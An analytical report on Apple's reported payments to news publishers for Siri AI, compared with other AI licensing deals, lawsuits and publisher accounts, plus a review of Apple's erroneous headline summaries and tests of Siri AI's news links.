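Apple already divides about half of the revenue from its Apple News+ subscription service among publishers, according to how long subscribers spend reading each title. This works for a service in which people open whole articles, but it would be hard to apply to Siri AI, where people spend most of their reading time on Apple's answer.

Sellers (2026), in *the influence of Apple News will grow as AI usage increases*, cites estimates by the research company Enders Analysis that Apple News+ has 1.7 million subscribers in the United Kingdom and that publishers' half of the revenue there is roughly $136 million. That is $80 per subscriber, so the figure presumably covers a year. If this estimate and the report of a $100 million pool are right, Apple has set aside less for Siri AI's answers worldwide than publishers receive from Apple News+ in the United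 Kingdom alone.

Enders also estimates that British national newspapers get 55 per cent of the time people spend on Apple News with 5 per cent of the titles, while magazines and digital outlets together get 22 per cent of the time with 68 per cent of the titles. The average national newspaper gets about 34 times as much reading time as the average magazine or digital outlet. These figures measure reading time, not payments, but payments from a pool divided by use might be similarly uneven. The figures also reflect Apple's choices, because Enders found that Apple often places newspapers it considers safe and good quality, such as The Times and The Daily Telegraph, in the prominent Top Stories section.

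Apple News+ has brought meaningful revenue to several news and magazine companies, but some publishers have left the service, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026). Both outcomes are what one would expect from a system that pays a few titles much more than the rest.

Apple has also tried to buy training rights. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that Apple had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, the owner of People magazine, about multiyear licences to train AI models on their archives. According to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI*, the proposed deals were worth at least $50 million. The published accounts do not make clear whether that figure was for each deal or for all of them together, and the reports about Siri AI have a similar gap.

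In 2023, some publishers found Apple's terms "too expansive" and its plans for using generative AI in news vague. Others were optimistic and pleased that Apple had asked before using their work. The Journal reported in August that some of Apple's earlier deals included training rights, but the summaries of its report do not name the publishers. Condé Nast and People Inc., which publishes People, are now partners for Siri AI, but NBC News is not among the 21 named groups.

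The change in what Apple wanted to buy helps explain why it offered to pay differently. Nobody can count how often a model uses an article after training, so the two sides have to agree on a price for the whole archive. With retrieval, the publisher can be paid for continuing use but gives up the certainty of a sum agreed in advance.

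## How the reported terms compare with other AI companies' news deals

News publishers had been making deals with AI companies for more than three years when Apple announced its partnerships. The Associated Press became the first major news organisation to sign with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2023. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list maintained by a public relations company, listed more than 40 deals by 26 November 2026. Eleven of Apple's 21 named partners had already made agreements with other AI companies.

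The table combines that list with Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), a running record from a British trade publication. The size of Perplexity's pool comes from Columbia Journalism Review. "Disclosed" means a company in the deal published the sum, and "reported" means journalists obtained it some other way, often from unnamed sources.

| Buyer and publisher | Date | What is licensed | Form of payment | Known sum |
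|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Axel Springer | December 2023 | Training and retrieval | Yearly, for three years | About $13 million a year (reported) |
| OpenAI: Financial Times | April 2024 | Retrieval, probably training | Not disclosed | $5 million to $10 million a year (reported) |
| OpenAI: News Corp | May 2024 | Training and retrieval | Five-year contract | More than $250 million in total (reported) |
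| OpenAI: The Washington Post | April 2025 | Retrieval | Not disclosed | None |
| OpenAI: publisher of The Times of India | September 2026 | Not disclosed | Yearly | About $5 million a year (reported) |
| Amazon: The New York Times | May 2025 | Training and retrieval | Yearly | $20 million to $25 million a year (reported) |
| Amazon: Reach (UK) | March 2026 | Retrieval, and use in Amazon's Nova model | By use | None |
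| Microsoft: People Inc., AP, USA TODAY Co. | Late 2025 | Retrieval | By use | None |
| Meta: CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and others | December 2025 | Retrieval | Not disclosed | None |
| Meta: News Corp | March 2026 | Training and retrieval | Yearly, for at least three years | Up to $50 million a year (reported) |
| Google: AP | January 2025 | Retrieval | Not disclosed | None |
| Google: more than 400 publications | December 2025, expanded October 2026 | Display in Google News and Gemini | Cash (reported) | None |
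| Perplexity: USA TODAY Co. | July 2025 | Retrieval | Share of advertising revenue | None |
| Perplexity: Comet Plus publishers | 2025 | Retrieval | Pool divided by use | $42.5 million in total (disclosed) |
| Anthropic: AP | November 2026 (reported) | Retrieval of election results | Not disclosed | None |
| Apple: 21 named groups | November 2026 | Retrieval | Pool divided by use (reported) | Possibly $100 million or more in total (reported) |

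Everything-PR has a dollar figure for only about one deal in five. Most of those figures concern very large publishers, so their average would overstate what a typical publisher gets. The Wall Street Journal reported the value of both News Corp deals and of Amazon's deal with The New York Times. The Journal was well placed to learn what its parent company would receive, but News Corp has not stated what OpenAI pays.

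Several early contracts are ending. AP's two-year agreement with OpenAI, which covered training on an archive going back to 1985, would have expired in July 2025 unless renewed, so the table omits it. Axel Springer's three-year agreement ends in December 2026. The terms of any renewal would be a better guide to the value of news than the original sums, because OpenAI now knows how often its users ask about news.

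Newer deals are more likely to separate training from retrieval. Le Monde let OpenAI use its articles for both in March 2024, but its May 2025 contract with Perplexity excludes training. It would therefore not be unusual for Apple's partners to have the right to refuse training, as they reportedly do.

### Where Apple's money falls on this scale

If $100 million a year were divided equally among the named groups, each would get about $4.8 million. That would be close to what OpenAI reportedly pays the publisher of The Times of India and slightly below the lowest estimate for the Financial Times. The New York Times gets four or five times as much from Amazon. If the $100 million were instead spread over three years, each group would get about $1.6 million a year, near the bottom of the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations in 2024.

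News Corp alone could receive about $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta. Apple's whole reported budget for more than 21 groups may be no bigger than that.

Apple seems to be buying fewer rights. News Corp's two deals and the Times's deal with Amazon cover training as well as retrieval, while Apple has announced only retrieval. Apple's partners can also sell the same articles to other companies, as People Inc. does with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. For a publisher like that, $4.8 million from Apple would add to other licensing income.

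An equal split is unlikely because the payments The Information described depend on use, and the groups vary widely in size. USA TODAY Co. owns more than 200 local titles as well as its national newspaper, while RNZ serves a country of about five million people. If the five most used groups took 60 per cent of a $100 million pool, they would average $12 million each and the other 16 would average $2.5 million.

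Apple's reported terms differ from the norm more in structure than in size. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, a survey of 44 deals, found that most combine a fixed payment with a variable one that depends on use. No report mentions a guaranteed minimum from Apple. A publisher could therefore earn almost nothing from Apple in a bad year, though in a good year it could earn more than it would from a small fixed contract.

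Without the Apple deal, some partners may have had no AI income. Neither list shows an earlier AI deal for the BBC, the Telegraph or any of the three Canadian groups. The Canadian groups are suing both OpenAI and Anthropic over the use of their work, but had not found an AI company to buy it.

### How payment by use works elsewhere

Microsoft runs a marketplace where publishers set the terms for licensing their content and companies that build AI products choose what they want for particular kinds of question, according to Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web*. Microsoft calls this use "grounding", which here means retrieval. Publishers receive payment for "delivered value" and get reports on how buyers used their work. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer.

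The right to set terms is valuable only if buyers cannot easily find a substitute. Suppose a recipe site charges 2 cents per use and Copilot uses it a million times, for $20,000 in income. If the site raises its price to 5 cents, Copilot might turn to other recipes and use the site only 100,000 times, cutting its income to $5,000. A news agency with the only reporter at a trial could raise its price more safely, but neither publisher could set a price in a pool like Apple's.

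"Delivered value" could also measure how much an article contributes to an answer. An article that supplies a whole answer might then earn more than one that confirms a date, whereas both would earn the same under a simple count. Paying by contribution would be fairer, but harder for the publisher to check.

Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025) reports that Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., called Microsoft's model "a la carte" and his own company's lump-sum deal with OpenAI "all you can eat". He was happy with either. Piers North, who runs the British newspaper group Reach, told his staff when he announced the Amazon deal that he preferred payment by use, because it gave Reach more control and more information about how Amazon used its articles. His argument depends on Amazon sharing that information.

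Perplexity, an AI search company, has tried two schemes. It began in July 2024 by promising publishers a share of the revenue from advertisements next to answers that referenced their articles. An answer without an advertisement earned the publisher nothing, however much it relied on the article. In 2025 Perplexity added a $42.5 million pool as part of Comet Plus, a subscription connected with its web browser, Comet. Columbia Journalism Review lists three kinds of use that count towards a publisher's payment:

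- a person using Comet opens the publisher's content;
- the content appears in the browser's AI search results;
- Comet's agent, software that carries out tasks for the user, draws on the content to complete one.

Comet Plus is the closest published parallel to what Apple reportedly does. A publisher can earn from it even when the reader never leaves the answer, but how much it earns depends heavily on how the three uses are weighted. Outlets that people choose to read would do well if a visit counted ten times as much as an appearance in search results, while most of the money would go to outlets that supply facts for answers if the two counted equally.

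ProRata, a start-up with an AI search engine called Gist, shares half of the search engine's revenue with publishers. Instead of counting articles, its software estimates how much each one contributed to an answer and divides the money accordingly. If a group of answers earned $1,000 and the software attributed 10 per cent of their content to one magazine, publishers would share $500 and the magazine would get $50. More than 500 publications had signed up by June 2025. But the method is secret, so publishers have to trust it. Half the revenue of a small search engine is also not much money, although the payments would grow with the business.

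Publishers have said much more about how these schemes work than about what they earn from them. Reach did not disclose how much its Amazon deal is worth. Seventeen publishers, including AP, People Inc. and The Washington Post, reportedly signed "six-figure" deals in June 2026 with Snowflake, a data company whose business customers use AI agents. Those deals combine flat fees with usage-based payments, so the reported figures don't show how much publishers earn from usage alone.

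### What licensing is worth in company accounts

Listed companies' published accounts are more reliable than leaks, but they rarely report AI licensing separately. People Inc. comes closest to doing so. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's results that its licensing revenue rose 49 per cent to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 13 per cent of the publishing business's $409.9 million revenue and 18 per cent of its digital revenue. Both shares are upper limits for AI licensing, because the licensing figure also includes Apple News and other partners.

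People Inc.'s licensing revenue rose by about $17 million from a year earlier, while its digital revenue as a whole rose by only $5 million. Without the extra licensing money, digital revenue would have fallen by about $12 million.

Licensing is a much smaller part of News Corp's business. News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June 2026. If OpenAI pays $50 million a year and Meta pays its maximum, the two deals come to about 1.1 per cent of that. The actual share for that year must have been lower, since the Meta deal began only in March. The company named higher content licensing revenue as one reason for growth at Dow Jones, the division that publishes the Journal. AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) reported that licensing and the football World Cup had also helped the News Media unit.

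Licensing makes up a larger share of profit than of revenue because the newspaper has already paid for the article and a second sale costs it little beyond lawyers and a data feed. If nearly all of the $100 million were profit, it would equal about 6 per cent of News Corp's $1.63 billion in operating earnings for the year, before items such as depreciation, interest and tax.

The New York Times Company had revenue of $768.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Press.pl's *The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów* (2026). Amazon's reported payments would be worth $5 million to $6.3 million a quarter, or 0.7 to 0.8 per cent of that revenue. The Times spent $3.8 million that quarter on lawsuits against other companies over generative AI, equal to more than half of Amazon's reported payments, according to figures in 久遠's *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に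 営業利益16.4%増* (2026). The Times could easily afford these legal costs, as its operating profit was $121.9 million.

Other publishers have reported smaller deals. Future, a British magazine group, said its December 2024 deal with OpenAI was "not financially material", meaning the sum was too small to affect an investor's decision. A deal with a well-known AI company therefore doesn't guarantee a publisher significant income.

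### What the courts have decided

The price of a licence depends partly on what an AI company could do without one. If courts allowed companies to use news articles without permission, Apple would need to pay only for extras such as faster access and paywalled stories. If courts required permission, publishers could ask for much more.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and three years later no court has ruled on the central question of whether training on its articles was lawful. The case has survived attempts to dismiss it and is still in pre-trial proceedings before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In January 2026, he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which The Times can search for answers that reproduce its articles or replace a visit to its site. The Times reportedly seeks billions of dollars. USA TODAY Co. sued OpenAI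 for $250 million in October 2026, but the court has paused that case until it rules in other cases.

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. UTS (2025), an Australian university, summarised two 2025 rulings in which judges accepted this defence for training on books. In the case against Meta, the authors lost because they gave no evidence that the training harmed their market. In the case against Anthropic, the ruling protected only training on legally obtained books and excluded some seven million pirated copies.

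Anthropic settled the dispute over the pirated books for €1.3bn, according to Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026). The settlement made careless copying look very expensive, but it is a poor guide to the price of news because the liability came from how Anthropic had obtained the books.

Neither ruling settles the law for Siri AI's answers, because both concerned training on books. An assistant that retrieves a news article on the day it is published competes with the publisher more directly than a model trained on an old novel does, so publishers may find it easier to prove harm to their market, which the plaintiffs in the Meta case failed to do.

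Retrieval also raises the question of what copyright protects. When CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos and images, Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." That is true, and anyone may report that a central bank has raised its interest rate. But an assistant that states this in its own words has a stronger defence than one that repeats three paragraphs of a newspaper's account. Publishers respond that the system must copy the whole article before it can write an answer, and that a detailed enough summary replaces the original. Fourteen publishers made the second argument against Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and won the first round, according to Press Gazette. Five of them are now Apple's partners: The Atlantic, Condé Nast, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star.

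Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, wants Perplexity to pay ¥16,500, about £83, for each of 119,467 articles it accuses the company of retrieving without a licence. No court has accepted that figure, but a company considering whether to pay for a licence has to allow for such claims.

A lawsuit can produce a deal without a verdict. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the two ended the case nine months later with a commercial agreement. News Corp, the Times, USA TODAY Co. and CNN all license their work to some AI companies while suing others. This approach, which News Corp's chief executive Robert Thomson calls "woo and sue", works best for publishers that can afford both negotiations and lawsuits.

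### Rules outside the United States

European Union law gives publishers a right to refuse AI training on their work. The Copyright Directive of 2019 allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can reserve it with machine-readable instructions on its site. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, is taking OpenAI to court and argues that its members had no way to opt out before the summer of 2023, when Denmark adopted the text and data mining exception.

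The directive also gives press publishers rights over the online use of their articles for two years after publication, but exempts links and very short extracts. It was drafted before AI assistants became common and does not mention their summaries. For now the rules have little effect on Apple's news answers, because Siri AI doesn't run on iPhones in the EU.

Britain's data mining exception, which dates from 2014, is narrower and covers only non-commercial research. British publishers therefore start from a stronger position on training done in Britain, but AI companies can train their models elsewhere.

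Under a 2021 Australian law, the government can designate a digital platform, which must then negotiate payment with news businesses and accept arbitration if the talks fail. Parliament wrote the law with Google and Facebook in mind, not AI assistants. A voluntary deal such as Apple's with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation gives a government less reason to extend such rules, which may be part of the deal's appeal to Apple.

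### Blocking crawlers

Anthropic long maintained that fair use covered its crawling and refused to pay news publishers. Some responded by blocking its crawler, which left its assistant, Claude, short of current news. In November 2026 Anthropic reportedly made its first news deal, which let Claude show AP's results on the night of the American midterm elections. Adweek reported the deal, citing two unnamed people, and IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) relayed the report. Neither Anthropic nor AP has confirmed it.

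Blocking may have contributed to Anthropic's deal with AP, but the deal's subject, election results, suggests that Anthropic was also paying for speed and reliability. Nobody owns the fact that a candidate won a seat, but AP collects the counts and declares winners, and on election night an hour's delay makes them almost worthless to a company answering questions. Anthropic would have had this reason to pay even if it was right about fair use. Apple's emphasis on "real-time reporting" fits the same explanation. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) asked whether the deal was a one-off or the start of wider payments, but a deal for one night's results is too little evidence to tell.

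Since May 2026, Dow Jones has told all crawlers to stay off its consumer news sites, except for more than 60 that it has approved. It wants AI companies to negotiate for access. However, crawlers can ignore these instructions, and an AI company may also get the articles from someone else. On 2 November 2026, the Times and three other newspapers sued Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine, accusing it of collecting their articles and selling them to Anthropic, Perplexity and other AI companies.

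Blocking Apple's crawler also works poorly if only one publisher does it, because Siri AI can use a competitor's report of the same event. It becomes a serious threat when many publishers act together or when one has something that others lack. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reported that more than 40 new members had joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Common standards would make it harder for a buyer to play publishers off against each other, provided that members kept to them even when offered a good deal.

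### Who benefits from licensing

The argument for licensing is that it pays for reporting while publishers expect fewer visits from readers. Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., said his company had pursued licences because "we don't see the traffic coming back" from AI platforms, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. People Inc.'s accounts support his reasoning, since licensing more than made up for the decline in its other digital revenue.

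Axios's deal with OpenAI has the clearest link to actual journalism. Axios used the money to open four local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama, though the deal was unusual in tying funding to expansion. OpenAI and Microsoft also put $10 million into a programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism charity, but it places people in American newsrooms to work on AI projects.

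Most licensing money goes into a publisher's general funds, which it can spend as it chooses. People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs despite its licensing growth. News Corp spent $643 million buying back its own shares in its last financial year, several times what its AI deals can have brought in. These facts don't prove that licensing failed to help journalists, since cuts might have been deeper without it, but they do show that a publisher's gain from licensing is not enough evidence that its newsroom gained too.

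The objection that licensing favours large publishers has better support. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI seemed to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. OpenAI has not followed that pattern strictly, since it has several partners in the United States and added two in France in November 2026, but nearly all its partners are prominent. The announced terms of its September deal with Village Media, a Canadian local news company, were funding, technical support and credits for OpenAI's services, with no cash figure.

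Large publishers would get more money under any system that reflects how much they publish, so larger payments alone do not prove unfairness. The gap may be small relative to revenue. News Corp's two deals are worth about 1 per cent of its revenue, which would be $20,000 for a local newspaper with revenue of $2 million. Google reportedly offered a few independent publishers five-figure yearly sums in 2024 to test an AI tool. Small publishers are at a greater disadvantage in getting an offer at all and in paying to negotiate it, since legal fees could use up much of $20,000.

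Many local newspapers can't easily sue AI companies on their own. The Times spent $3.8 million on AI litigation in one quarter, which is more than many of them earn in a year. In June 2026, more than 30 American local publishers with about 400 titles jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

Small publishers can also sell together. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance made an agreement with Bria, an AI company, that any of its roughly 2,200 members can join. Bria keeps half the revenue from the product that uses their articles, and the publishers divide the other half according to how much their articles are used. This gives every member an offer, but the money may be split among many publishers. If the product earned $10 million a year and every member joined, the average publisher would receive about $2,300.

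## Apple's withdrawn headline summaries and the first checks of Siri AI's links

Licensed news can make an assistant more accurate only if its errors come from poor or missing sources. But in late 2024, an Apple feature that shortened news alerts produced false headlines under the names of the BBC and The New York Times, although both had reported the news correctly. Nieman Lab found a different problem when it checked Siri AI on 30 November 2026. The answers seemed reasonable, but most of the links didn't lead to the stories in the answers.

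### How three alerts became one line

When an iPhone received several alerts from the same app, Apple Intelligence could replace them with a single line containing a short phrase for each alert. Apple said this would reduce interruptions. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, believed that a three-billion-parameter Apple model wrote the summaries on the phone. If so, neither Apple nor the publisher could read a summary before the user did.

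The feature reached the United Kingdom in December 2024. That week it combined three BBC News alerts into a line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The rest of the line, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, so a reader who recognised those two stories had some reason to believe the first.

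A similar summary, including the words "Netanyahu arrested", had appeared under The New York Times's name on 21 November. The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, posted a screenshot of the summary. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and the Times declined to comment.

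Other summaries contained different kinds of errors. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary that changed an anti-vaccine lawyer to a "vaccine lawyer", reversing the meaning. ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* cites a BBC Sport summary saying that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about another player, so the model had added a name rather than just cutting words.

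These examples show that the feature made serious errors, but not how often, because people are much more likely to post a screenshot of a false headline than of a correct one. Apple let users report bad summaries but had not disclosed how many reports it received, and calculating an error rate would also require the total number of summaries.

### Why better sources would not have prevented the errors

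Apple's model introduced the error when it rewrote the BBC's alerts. The alerts came directly from the BBC's app and were current, correct and written by professional journalists, so the model already had about as good a source as a licensing deal could supply.

Headlines are also difficult to shorten safely. Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, pointed out that a headline is already a shortened version of an article, and argued that shortening it again removes context the publisher thought necessary. Dropping the word "warrant", for example, turns an arrest that might never happen into one that has. Mantia suggested showing the first part of each original headline instead. A cut-off headline can also mislead, but it contains only words the publisher wrote.

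Better sources do help with other errors. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told some users to put non-toxic glue on pizza to keep the cheese in place. The advice apparently came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. An assistant that relied on edited journalism would be less likely to repeat it.

Some illustrative figures show how much a licence might improve answers. Suppose Siri AI finds suitable articles for 95 per cent of questions, those articles are correct 99 per cent of the time, and the model represents them correctly 95 per cent of the time. If errors at each stage are independent, the share of correct answers is:

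0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 89.3 per cent

If the partners' reporting raises the first figure to 99 per cent, the result rises to 93.1 per cent, which is a worthwhile gain. But even with perfect search and articles, 5 per cent of answers would still be wrong, because the licence does not improve the model's reading or writing.

We can't infer the last of those percentages for Siri AI from the old errors. Apple now has larger and newer models, and they may receive whole articles, or at least long extracts, while the old feature worked from only a few words. A longer source gives a model more context, but also more names, dates and claims to confuse.

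### What Apple changed

The BBC complained to Apple and said that its audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name. Apple declined to comment when the BBC reported the complaint. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature, arguing that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". Willison argued that language models should not summarise headlines without human review. Such review would be very hard to provide for summaries written separately on millions of phones.

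Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025) reported the change on 16 January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint. Summaries of messages and other notifications continued, but Apple put them in italics to distinguish them from original text. It also let users turn summaries off for individual apps from the lock screen, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*.

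Apple began warning people who turned the feature on that it would "occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning" of a notification, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. Users could choose which categories of app to summarise, and those who selected news and entertainment saw a message that those summaries would return in a future update.

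Apple brought back news summaries with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to include news apps, and beside that option Apple warns that a summary may change a headline's meaning and that they should verify the information. These changes make summaries easier to recognise and refuse, but the warning doesn't make them more accurate, and it leaves the checking to people who turned them on to save time.

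Readers could easily check a summary, because the original alerts were one tap away on the same phone. The false headlines still caused trouble, since many people only glance at their lock screens. Siri AI's answers, which are in Apple's words, are harder to check, because users can compare them with the reporting only if the links lead to it.

### Nieman Lab's three questions

Scire, Nieman Lab's deputy editor, asked Siri AI for news around Boston, for Monday's news and for the weekend's news. The table shows what Scire reported about the answers and their links.

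| Question | Stories in the answer | Links | Where the links led |
|---|---|---|---|
| News around Boston | Not listed by Scire | 3 | Homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |
| Monday's news | The end of the hurricane season; an Amazon conference; failed talks on a unity government in Israel; a White House statement on Nvidia export controls; a reported plan for Kim Jong Un to visit China | 2 | A USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup from DailyAI |
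| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to American data centres; Spain's political shift to the right | 2 | A South African news site, on a United Nations conference; a press release about a supply chain index |

Only one of the seven links led to an article by a named partner, and that article was on Yahoo's site. The other six led to outlets not on Apple's list.

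Scire criticized Siri AI's links but found that it "answered reasonably well" and didn't accuse it of giving false news. However, Scire didn't describe checking each statement, and a short list of headlines can seem reasonable even if a detail is wrong.

The weekend answer is the clearest failure, because neither link was about any of the three main stories. Siri AI must have either taken its information about the bank, the Iranian threats and Spain from pages it did not link to, or found it mentioned in passing on pages about something else, which would be poor sources for a reader.

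Monday's answer is harder to judge. The Yahoo article's web address describes it as live updates on Florida news, which could well include the end of the hurricane season. DailyAI's roundup might have covered the export controls. Neither page seems a likely source for the talks in Israel or Kim's trip. If we generously assume that the pages covered the hurricane season and the export controls, Siri AI gave usable sources for two of the five stories.

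Siri AI may have chosen some of the links by searching on the user's words, without matching the pages to the sentences it wrote. The South African page has "in-the-news-today-30-november-2026" in its address, and the press release about supply chains has "November 2026" in its title. Both match a question about the latest news, but not the events in the answer. This is a guess from a few addresses, but it would explain why a sound answer had irrelevant links.

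GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) ran no test of its own but explained why the Boston links were also weak. A homepage link can send readers to the right newspaper without giving them a way to check Siri AI's answer. The homepage changes through the day, so a reader who opens the Globe that evening may find a different lead story. Even if the original story is still there, the reader has to work out which headline matches Siri AI's sentence.

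Having few links is not always a fault, as GeekRadar also noted. One article can support several facts, so two links would be enough for five stories if both pages covered them well. Links are useful when they let a reader get from a particular statement to the passage that supports it, however many there are.

### What three questions can establish

Scire's check found at least one answer without the source links that Apple promises in general. This is enough to show that the feature did not always work as described, but not to establish how often the links fail.

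One of the seven links, or 14 per cent, led to a partner article. If the links were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from less than 1 per cent to 58 per cent. The true uncertainty is greater because the links came from only three answers, and one bad search can affect every link in an answer.

The questions were also unusually broad. To summarize the day's news, the assistant must choose among thousands of events and find a source for each one it mentions, while a question about one court ruling needs only one good article. Siri AI may do better on specific questions than it did here. Boston was also a difficult test of the partnerships, because none of the newspapers Apple names is based there.

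Scire published the results on the afternoon of the announcement, when Siri AI was still in beta and may not yet have had most of the partners' reporting.

Scire did not ask the same questions before the deals, so the check cannot show how the deals affected the links, if at all. It also does not include Apple's side. Apple did not answer a request for comment, but that request may have been about the payments rather than the links.

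### Other hands-on tests of Siri AI

Reviewers had used Siri AI heavily before the deals, but mostly for other things. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, discussed 125 tests by the technology writer David Pogue and agreed with him that the new assistant works well but not perfectly. Pogue advised readers to "learn to trust it".

Pogue's examples were largely personal, such as finding a driving licence number. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) also includes a log of requests from one busy day. Siri AI correctly gave the time of a flight and found a restaurant's name from old photos. When Pogue asked for the nearest food, it suggested a vending machine inside a locked government building.

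People can often check answers like these. Pogue later found the restaurant photo, and he discovered the problem with the vending machine by walking there. Someone who asks about coalition talks in Israel can't check the answer in these ways and must rely on the links. Siri AI's success with flights and restaurants is therefore a weak reason to trust its answers about the news.

*Siri Successes and Failures*, a post by a podcaster writing as podfeet (2026), came closer to testing Siri AI on news. One screenshot shows Siri AI explaining that Anthropic had warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI in a financial filing for its stock market listing. The post includes the answer as an illustration and does not assess the answer's sources.

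According to the same post, Siri AI usually sent a Telegram message when asked but sometimes replied that it couldn't, so a single test can be misleading. A fault that opened other apps' windows had also disappeared with version 27.2 of the Mac software, so test results may be out of date after the next update.

Scire's is the only published check of Siri AI's news links to have come to light so far.

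### How to test the links fairly

A better test would use fixed questions, written before the testers see any answers. The questions should ask about specific events and background as well as for general news. Some should concern places the partners cover closely, and others places they don't, such as Boston. Testers in several regions would ask the questions over several days, because the news and the available sources change. They would also repeat some questions on the same day to see how much the answers vary.

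Twenty questions a day for 10 days in four regions would produce 800 answers. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for a percentage would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. The actual margin would be larger because many answers would concern the same events, but the result would still be far more precise than one based on three questions.

For every answer, the testers would separate the individual claims and check whether each one is true. Then they would open every link and record which claims the page supports. Two measures would summarise the results:

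link coverage = claims supported by a linked page ÷ all claims

link precision = links that support at least one claim ÷ all links

Suppose an answer contains five claims and two links. One linked article supports four of the claims and the other supports none. Coverage is 80 per cent and precision is 50 per cent. If we count each of the three main stories in Scire's weekend answer as one claim, both measures are zero. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true, and an answer that repeated a partner's mistake would get full marks, so the testers would report accuracy separately.

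The testers should save each linked page when they open it. GeekRadar gives the example of a news agency story that changes between morning and afternoon and might include a new figure. If the testers checked a morning answer against the afternoon version, they might blame Siri AI for an error it didn't make. They should also record the software version and whether each link leads to a partner's own site, another site carrying the partner's story, or a homepage.

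The testers would need results from before the deals to measure what changed. Some may still exist because the Siri app keeps past conversations, so people who asked about the news in October could compare those answers with new ones. But the answers would cover different events, and few people will have asked a balanced set of questions.

Apple's promise to add publishers offers a better opportunity to measure the partnerships' effect. Suppose testers start measuring before the next group joins, and coverage then rises from 50 to 65 per cent for subjects the new partners report on and from 50 to 58 per cent for other subjects. The 8-point rise for other subjects would probably reflect general improvements to the software. The new partners might explain the remaining 7 points or so, provided the two sets of subjects would otherwise have improved equally.

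## What systematic tests show about AI answers to news questions

AI assistants answered factual questions about the news much better in 2026 than in 2025, but researchers have done less to check whether the assistants' links have improved too. In mid-2025, journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of answers from four assistants. In February 2026, the best chatbots chose the right answer to about 95 per cent of questions about the latest news. These figures measure different things, so comparing them overstates the improvement.

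### The main tests of 2025

The 45 per cent comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for inaccuracies, poor sourcing, opinions presented as facts, added editorial comment and missing context. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

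The 45 per cent includes answers whose only significant problem was sourcing. The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31 per cent of answers, with accuracy in 20 per cent and with context in 14 per cent. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 per cent for ChatGPT and 30 per cent for Perplexity. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18 and 22 per cent. Gemini's answers very often failed on sourcing alone, and 42 per cent of them gave no link to a specific page.

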